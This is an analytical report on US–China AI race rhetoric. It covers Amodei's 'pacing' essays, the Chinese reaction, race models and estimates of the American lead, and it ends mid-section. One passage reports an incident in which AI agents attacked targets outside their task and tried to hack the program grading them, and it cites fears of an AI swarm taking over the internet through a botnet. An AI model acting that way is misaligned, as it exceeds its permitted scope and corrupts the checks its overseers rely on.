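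Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. By September, satellite photographs had cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four. The administration still expanded its missile programmes and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet inferiority, and after the crisis the Soviet Union built up its own force.

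The missile gap is close to what critics of AI race rhetoric fear, because a false claim created political pressure that continued after officials knew it was false. But the Soviet Union was trying to build missiles, and American planners also wanted a force that could survive a surprise attack. Eisenhower's restraint suggests that good information can help a leader resist rhetoric, at least when the person who has the information also makes the decision, though it seems to have less effect if it arrives after a politician has promised to close the gap, as Kennedy's expansion suggests.

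Work on the atomic bomb continued after Nazi Germany, the feared rival, was out of the race. Many scientists had joined the project because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project that December after learning that the Germans had given up. No other scientist there is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Robert Oppenheimer later recalled that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

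Secrecy explains part of this, since many of the scientists knew nothing of the Strasbourg documents until later. America was also still at war with Japan, had spent about two billion dollars on the project, and was beginning to think about the Soviet Union. By then the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Similarly, proof that China was not racing to superintelligence might not slow American developers much, because they would still have investors and data centres and would still be competing with one another.

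### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence would come from a study that changed only the wording and measured how decision-makers behaved. No study so far has done both. The table ranks the evidence by how close it comes to this standard, strongest first.

| Evidence | Whose behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to state legislators | Elected officials and their staff | Measures clicks, not votes |
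| Games with different names | Volunteers | Low stakes and nothing to do with AI |
| Responses to rivals' releases | Frontier developers | The competition changed as well as the words |
| Lobbying and legislation | Lawmakers and presidents | No comparison without the China argument |
| Arms-race news articles | The public | Every group read about a race |
| AI race game | Volunteers | The wording never changed |
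| Missile gap and atomic bomb | Earlier governments | Many other causes |
| Polls on China and regulation | Voters | Answers cost nothing |

There is better evidence that developers respond to rivals' products than that they respond to rhetoric. There is no documented case of a company shortening its safety tests because of a speech about China. Rhetoric more plausibly affects governments, especially on chip controls, but people who invoke competition with China have lost important fights over safety laws. The experiments with renamed games are a reason not to dismiss rhetoric altogether.

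### A study that could settle it

Independent researchers could answer much of the question with developers' own records. They would need confidential access to planned and actual release dates, hours spent on safety tests, and managers' stated reasons for changing schedules. They could then compare the weeks after a strong Chinese release, a strong American release, and a major speech or policy document, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, that came with no new model. If companies cut their testing after speeches as well as after releases, rhetoric would be adding pressure of its own. To learn whether American rhetoric affects Chinese developers, the researchers would need the same records from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and Beijing's permission to see them.

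An experiment could isolate the effect of calling AI development a "race". Researchers could have AI company staff and government officials from both countries play a version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game, and call it a "race" for half of them and a "development programme" for the rest. Some players in each group would see their rival's choices, as inspections might allow, and others would not, which would show whether inspections cancel the effect of the name. If half the players under one name chose Unsafe in the first round, researchers would need about 385 people under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% under the other. They would need considerably more people to test whether inspections change that effect.

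## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the Chinese response

Nobody has run such a study, but an episode in September 2026 came fairly close to a direct test. Amodei, who had argued for two years that democracies must stay ahead of China, published an essay that asked the whole industry to slow down for safety and also demanded an American lead. Chinese officials and newspapers replied within days. Their replies show which part they objected to, but not whether any Chinese developer changed its plans.

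### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

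He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Under "pacing", as he defined it, companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders check that they have.

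His plan, published on September 12, has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Competition law restricts such agreements between rivals, so they would need the government's help.
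3. America and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have". If American developers slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese developers that had not slowed would overtake them. Amodei therefore wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

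To do that, he wanted Washington to deny China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also asked for stronger measures against distillation. ETV Bharat's *Beijing Hits Back At Anthropic CEO's Call To Curb China's AI Development* (2026) opens with his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

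Yet he also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four levels of agreement he proposed, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War agreements that capped long-range missiles.

The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, goes further in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* and argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step could help, because they would see what a company was training. But a speed limit on both countries would require DeepSeek and Alibaba to admit evaluators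 whom the US government trusted.

### Support from rival companies

Altman backed the essay the same day in a post reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

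Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Neither mentioned chips or China in these replies. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

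### Who said what in China

News reports muddled the Chinese response. Stan wrote that China's Commerce Ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", but the ministry had said almost exactly this on September 9, three days before the essay came out. It was answering an advisory in which three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* and a report published that day, Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, show the date and subject.

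In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, but it comes from an editorial in Global Times, a state-run newspaper. This mistake makes the Chinese government's reaction look harsher than it was.

The Foreign Ministry did respond, twice. On September 14 a Reuters reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the call to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger America. Guo condemned what Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) translates as "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Chinese for "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading threat narratives of all kinds", so he was objecting to the way Amodei had described China. He didn't say whether developers should slow down.

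The next day Bloomberg asked Guo to elaborate, and to say how China assessed dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons. In the answer the ministry published, he accused nobody this time and said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly the safeguards against losing control of it must improve. He cited Framework 3.0, released the day before, which raises both of Amodei's worries.

These two answers are the best evidence in the episode about the effect of wording. When a question about the essay included the warning about a Chinese lead, the spokesperson responded with an accusation. A day later, the same spokesperson came close to agreeing when asked about the dangers the essay described. But this is only one pair of answers, and the ministry may have used the extra day to prepare a calmer line or wanted less friction before Xi's visit to Washington later that month.

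### The newspapers

China Daily, the Communist Party's main English-language newspaper, said the appeal was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", to obtain favourable policies in Washington, and to keep investors excited. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But the newspaper concluded by calling for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. It argued that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes such cooperation harder.

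Global Times was more hostile. Its September 13 editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It also quoted three researchers, whose comments Stan summarises. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe the technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

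Many of the Chinese complaints were about money. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), the analyst Zhang Xiaorong accused the leading companies of trying to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers", and Liu Dian of Fudan University said that tests and audits would burden small developers more than large ones. The newspaper noted that the essay had appeared a day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a public share sale. It also listed the company's orders for compute, including $45 billion worth from the cloud company Nscale and more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years.

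Those orders don't contradict pacing as Amodei defined it, since he never proposed to stop training and a company also needs compute to serve its customers. The suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss, and Americans shared it. David Sacks called the proposal "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry had obtained rules to protect itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom is dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and objected to letting the industry police itself. This criticism doesn't depend on what Amodei said about China.

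### Part 2

Global Times made one good point in September, that Anthropic itself had not slowed down. On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

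The essay also proposes principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one by one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The principles would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also set a speed limit to prevent AI research from becoming fully automated, and the last principle is pacing itself. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

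The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small partly because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and the delay did not bind OpenAI or Google. The delay therefore matters mostly as a precedent. Anthropic had strong rivals and was preparing to sell shares, but it still chose to start its next model later. This suggests that competitive pressure leaves a company some room for caution, but that a company acting alone gains very little time for everyone else.

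### What the essay changed

The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel within two weeks of the September essay. The angry reaction in China did not prevent this narrow agreement, but the essay doesn't deserve credit for it either. Trump and Xi were already planning to meet, and the Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* reported three days before Amodei published that China was willing to discuss AI. The Commerce Ministry said so on September 9, in the same statement that accused Washington of hegemony, and cited an existing agreement between the two leaders to set up a dialogue.

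The essay was also not to blame for the lack of any agreement to slow down. Bessent had ruled out a pause on September 8, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown too. With both opposed, an agreement had little chance at the summit, whatever the Chinese newspapers wrote.

The 16 models that Chinese firms released in September are weak evidence of a response to Amodei. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so they must have started most of these long before September 12. The number is also hard to interpret without figures for other months. If timing alone counted as evidence, Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from the model it released in October would suggest that Chinese developers were taking Amodei's advice.

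The episode therefore shows an effect on what Chinese officials and newspapers said, but none on what either government agreed to or how fast developers trained models. The essay could still have a slower effect if it made things harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules, as Trump's action plan reportedly did in 2025, but that would be hard to detect from outside.

### Amodei's reasons for joining the two

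Amodei had a logical reason to put the lead and the slowdown in one essay. Chinese developers were six to seven months behind, according to an estimate published in December in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. If American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, they have about half a year, not the year or two he wanted. A longer slowdown requires either a longer lead or China's agreement. Chip controls are a way to extend the lead in case China never agrees, and they also address Bessent's objection that "the Chinese won't pause".

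ChinaTalk, however, estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to copy. An American slowdown would therefore slow them somewhat too, so it could last longer than Amodei's rule implies, even without tighter controls.

Other critics doubt that the plan would reach the pacing stage. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America needed to be, nobody had a clear answer, and she suspects that no lead will ever feel large enough. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ETV Bharat, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute. By The New Indian Express's count, Amodei spent three paragraphs on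 chips and one sentence on his only concrete offer to Beijing, which was about sharing data on incidents.

The newspaper also applies the model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan, which it places in the "Subversion" case, where the leader should pause but the laggard should race. It argues that this case ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The model supports this. With the same values as before, if chip controls raised America's chance of winning an even contest from 88% to 95%, the cost of catastrophe at which China should pause would rise from about 3.6 to 3.9. Controls therefore make China slightly less willing to pause, but Beijing's own estimate of the danger matters far more.

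### A differently worded appeal

In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers had made an appeal without the demands about China. They asked their government to "support an international effort" to build the tools for pacing, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Their central request did not name a rival, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Chinese scientists have also signed similar warnings, as Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin did in London in April. If Amodei had written only about the dangers, evaluators and an agreement with Beijing, some of these scientists might have supported him in public, which would have helped Chinese advocates of safety rules.

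A softer essay probably wouldn't have changed Chinese policy, because the chip controls would have stayed in force and Chinese officials would have remembered Anthropic's earlier papers. Around the same time, Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) uses this remark in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* to argue that Amodei is encouraging an AI cold war. Any appeal by the head of Anthropic would have met some suspicion in Beijing, so a joint statement with a Chinese developer or scientist would have had a better chance than a softer essay.

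Amodei might have lost support in Congress if he had left out the China passages, since many members would want to know how America would stay ahead. There is little sign that the passages helped him elsewhere in Washington, since Trump rejected the appeal. The executives who backed him praised the pacing and the evaluators, and might well have backed a version that deferred chip controls.

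## Whether a larger American lead makes developers safer and agreement easier

Amodei's plan for a slowdown depends on America's lead, which Anthropic wants to extend to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic also expects a longer lead to help America bargain with China. Its critics think trying to get so far ahead would make China less willing to compromise. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, and Kimmel doubts that a country will accept limits while it is behind. Both sides could be partly right, since a long lead might make developers more careful and still make a treaty harder to reach.

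### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model of AI races that researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

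Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The more careful the leader is, the easier it is for the second team to overtake by being reckless. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when:

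*s* = Δ/*e*

This is the highest level of safety the leader can choose before the second team does better by overtaking. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.3. That would give the second team an expected payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.1 if it lost. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5, as does halving the enmity to 0.4. Doing both makes the leader completely safe.

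In this model, rhetoric would matter by changing the teams' enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the second team's. So while America is ahead, the important question is how bad an American victory looks to the Chinese. Promises of lasting dominance could make it look worse, and a credible promise to share the gains could make it look better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include such a promise.

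A policy that widens the lead can therefore reduce the leader's safety. Suppose new chip controls raised America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the controls and the speeches defending them raised Chinese enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Widening the lead increases safety only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does.

The nearest rival may also be American. In late November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the best Chinese model on one widely used leaderboard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If rivals differ in enmity, the most threatening one limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose OpenAI is 0.1 behind Anthropic and has an enmity of 0.3, while Moonshot is 0.4 behind and has an enmity of 0.8. OpenAI limits Anthropic's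 safety to 0.33 and Moonshot limits it to 0.5. Doubling the lead over Moonshot would therefore not let Anthropic be any safer, and a law that bound both Anthropic and OpenAI would help more.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues also model teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than recklessness. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). The safety level cannot exceed 1 in either case.

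The table applies their formulas to two teams, and shows the chance of a disaster in each case.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when neither team knows how capable either one is. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and when two teams know they are almost level, a small cut could decide the race. Teams that know neither have less reason to cut. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or each other's as well depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

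These figures are averages over every possible lead. When the lead is large, telling everyone about it makes the race safer, because the second team can see that it would have to take enormous risks to win. The dangerous case is a close contest that everyone can see, and the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 nearly produced one. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and Kimi K3 then beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of front-end coding. The race model predicts that American developers would respond by taking fewer precautions, but two months later several of their chief executives called for a slowdown, at least in public.

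Ding cites this model against Anthropic, but the passage he quotes in ChinAI is about the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues say there that when teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. The model's formula for a known lead supports Anthropic, since a larger lead makes the leader safer if enmity stays the same. Ding could argue more strongly from the model's enmity variable, because he thinks the means of gaining a lead will damage relations with China.

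### What the model leaves out

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* each choose a safety level once. They can't pause, steal each other's work, attack or sign an agreement, and nobody's enmity can exceed 1, so no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller model could let enmity differ between teams or have the race unfold over time. For American policy, the most serious limitation is that luck determines a team's lead. A government that gains its lead by restricting a rival's chips may also change the rival's attitude.

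More recent models follow the race over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern the paper examines, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This resembles Amodei's account of pacing, because a longer lead allows a longer pause. But the follower never slows down in return, so the leader has to rebuild its lead after each pause. The paper also finds that when the risk of disaster is low, two firms that start level can't sustain joint pacing permanently.

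A larger danger doesn't solve the problem if the firms can't monitor each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk would stop if, and only if, their rivals did. When they can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will quit first.

This complicates the finding that ignorance is safest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes to Fudenberg and Koh the result that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The 2013 model concerns information about how much a team could gain by taking risks, while the newer models concern information about whether a rival is still racing, which a firm needs before it can safely slow down. Inspectors would reveal both kinds of information, so an agreement to let them in should also stop the two sides from using what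 they learn to race harder.

A lead may also fail to satisfy the country that has it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". On this formula, an extra unit of capability adds as much to the security of a country two years ahead as to that of a country a week behind, so no lead would be long enough for a country to slow down without losing some security. That would explain why nobody in Washington could tell Qian how far ahead America needed to be.

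### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead from 2026 range from about three to nine months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies large language models, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. According to Head Topics, he notes the day a model's weights became public, then looks back for the first public closed model that scored at least as well. He uses one fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so that later changes to the tests don't distort the comparison.

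By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The figure rises by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the increase doesn't mean that Moonshot's model got worse.

The research group Epoch AI publishes several estimates, listed with their dates in its *Open-weight models*. It compares open-weight models with closed ones, on a general index and separately on hacking, and also compares Chinese models directly with American ones. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, bases its figure on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's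 *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
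| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

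Raschka's estimate and Epoch AI's latest one differ mainly because Raschka measures general ability and Epoch AI measures hacking. Kimi K3, for example, ranked third in the world on general ability in July, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at hacking. This difference matters for coordination because much of the official alarm about AI concerns hacking, where the American lead may be longest.

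Even for general ability, the measured size of the American lead depends on the choice of tests. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on December 3, about 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. On Artificial Analysis's newer index, which includes a test of how often models make things up, Kimi scored 47 in late November, about 28% below Claude's 65.

None of these measures is quite the lead Amodei has in mind. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they can miss a strong Chinese model whose developer withholds the weights, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship. They also compare publicly available models, although American developers sometimes hold back their best ones. They show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, not how long Chinese developers will need to catch up. But on any of the 2026 estimates, the American lead would have to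 grow by at least three months to reach the bottom of Anthropic's range.

### The gap in compute

America's advantage in compute is much larger. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated that America had about ten times as much compute as China in 2025, and that this was worth a lead of one to two years. It also cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government allowed sales of advanced chips to China, the advantage could shrink to about two to one.

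Since these projections were made, Washington has cleared some Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, which should narrow the gap, and restricted their use of overseas data centres, which should widen it. China's own chips are still far behind. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware.

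Alexander thinks America's compute advantage is worth one to two years, but it has produced a lead of three to nine months. Copying probably explains much of the difference. Alexander observes that most advances in one country soon reach the other, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to copy, which is within his range. So stopping distillation might widen the lead more than stopping chip sales would, at least for a while. American developers have been making their models harder to distil, which Tom's Hardware gives as one reason the gap could reach nine months.

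### What safety costs

Alexander argues that safety rules would use up very little of the lead. The laws that American politicians were debating in 2025 would make companies publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the same work. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%, and he adds another 1% for likely future demands such as outside audits.

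A tenfold advantage in compute would then fall to about 9.8. If ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, the lead would shrink by three to six days. Alexander compares this with chip exports, which could eliminate most of America's advantage, and notes that some people who oppose safety rules because of China have also supported selling it chips.

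He isn't sure that safety rules would slow America down at all relative to China. California's SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect their model weights, which also makes the weights harder for Chinese spies to steal. Chips that report their location would help inspectors check an agreement and, until there is one, help customs officers catch smugglers. A small accident caused by AI could lead to panicked regulation that costs far more than testing.

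Alexander's figure covers testing for danger but not responding to it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the difference using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though they were not replying to Alexander. A developer has a safety range, which extends to the most capable AI it could build or use safely, and a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built or used so far. It is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Tests can show that the frontier is about to leave the range, but the developer then has to stop until its safety research catches up, which could take a year even if the test cost only 1% as much as the training run.

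*Racing to the precipice* implies that a developer can take every safety precaution if its lead is at least *e* × *T*, where *e* is the rival's enmity and *T* is the number of months the precautions would take. Suppose enmity is 0.8. If safety takes only the six days implied by Alexander's figures, America's present lead is far more than enough. If it takes the extra year or two of research that Amodei wants, the leader needs a lead of about 10 to 19 months. Halving enmity to 0.4 would reduce this to between 5 and 10 months, which America may already have. These enmity figures are invented, but people who agree on the size of the lead can still disagree about whether it is enough, because some expect safety to mean tests and paperwork and others expect it to mean long stops.

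### Whether a lead would buy safety

Even a large enough lead makes developers safer only if they use it for safety. Amodei suggested using six months of a two-year lead, or a quarter of it, this way. A quarter of the present lead would be three to ten weeks, and Anthropic's recent delay of at least six weeks falls within that range. However, the AI Futures Project expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

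Much of the pressure to race would remain even without China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into three parts: a company's impatience for results, the fact that other people would bear much of the harm from a disaster, and competition with rivals. A longer lead over Chinese developers would reduce only part of the third, because American companies would still compete with each other.

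A larger lead might not make Washington feel secure enough to give some of it up, either. Qian thinks Americans judge the race by many things besides the quality of AI models. They point out, for example, that China generates about twice as much electricity as America. She replies that industry uses almost two thirds of it, and that Chinese developers lack the advanced chips to turn more of it into useful compute. Americans also point to researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If the fear comes from beliefs like these, extending the lead by another six months may not remove it, and better information about China might do more to reduce it.

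### Whether a lead makes agreement easier

Some evidence suggests that confidence in a lead makes an American president more willing to talk. In an AFP report that The Straits Times carried in November 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's belief that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. Bessent had said much the same in May. If they are right, alarm about Chinese progress makes even modest talks harder to approve.

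But the American lead was not large at the time of the 2026 agreement. In September, when the two governments agreed on the incident channel, The Korea Times quoted Samm Sacks as calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Whatever confidence Trump needed to make the agreement, it didn't require the lead of a year or two that Anthropic wants. He may have been more confident than the measurements justified.

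Agreements to limit development may work differently. China accepted a dialogue while it was behind, which shows that a weaker country will discuss accidents. Whether a weaker country would also accept limits was never tested, because Washington had already ruled out a pause. The formal models mostly support Kimmel on this point. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a pattern in which the follower keeps racing, and Roussel and colleagues find that the follower must fear disaster more than the leader does before it will pause. In both models, the follower would give up a chance to overtake the leader by holding back.

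Anthropic could answer that a country with no hope of overtaking has less to lose by signing. This is reasonable, but it requires a lead so large that Beijing gives up, and Beijing might try harder instead. Alexander considers a version of this worry, guessing that chip independence is perhaps China's fifth national priority and that a very large American lead might make it the first. He dismisses as too convoluted the idea of keeping the lead small now so that it can be bigger later. But besides building chips, a government that feared permanent inferiority could turn to sabotage or theft, or refuse further talks.

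### What would settle the question

America's new rule on overseas data centres offers a way to test both claims because, if it works, it will widen the lead for reasons unrelated to American developers' own choices about safety. Z.ai has already postponed some releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware, but such an early report is weak evidence of the rule's lasting effects.

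If a longer lead makes developers safer, we would expect American companies to use some of the added time for longer tests or later training runs. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after the rule took effect, but it had been calling for a slowdown since September, so similar delays at OpenAI and Google would be better evidence. If those companies lengthen their tests only when they are ahead of each other, the size of the lead over China is not what keeps their tests short.

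Watching what Beijing offers as it falls further behind would test whether a larger American lead makes bargaining easier. Anthropic's argument would gain support if Chinese officials became willing to discuss limits on development that they had refused to discuss when the gap was smaller. Ding's would gain support if they demanded relief from chip controls first, or suspended the dialogue. The test would be much clearer if Washington announced in advance how many months' lead it would need, and on which index, before it agreed to slow down.

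## What the official talks have produced

Since 2024, official talks between the two governments, known as Track 1, have produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, a vaguer understanding about other military uses of AI, a regular dialogue, and an agreement to set up an incident channel. They have not produced limits on development.

### Geneva and Lima

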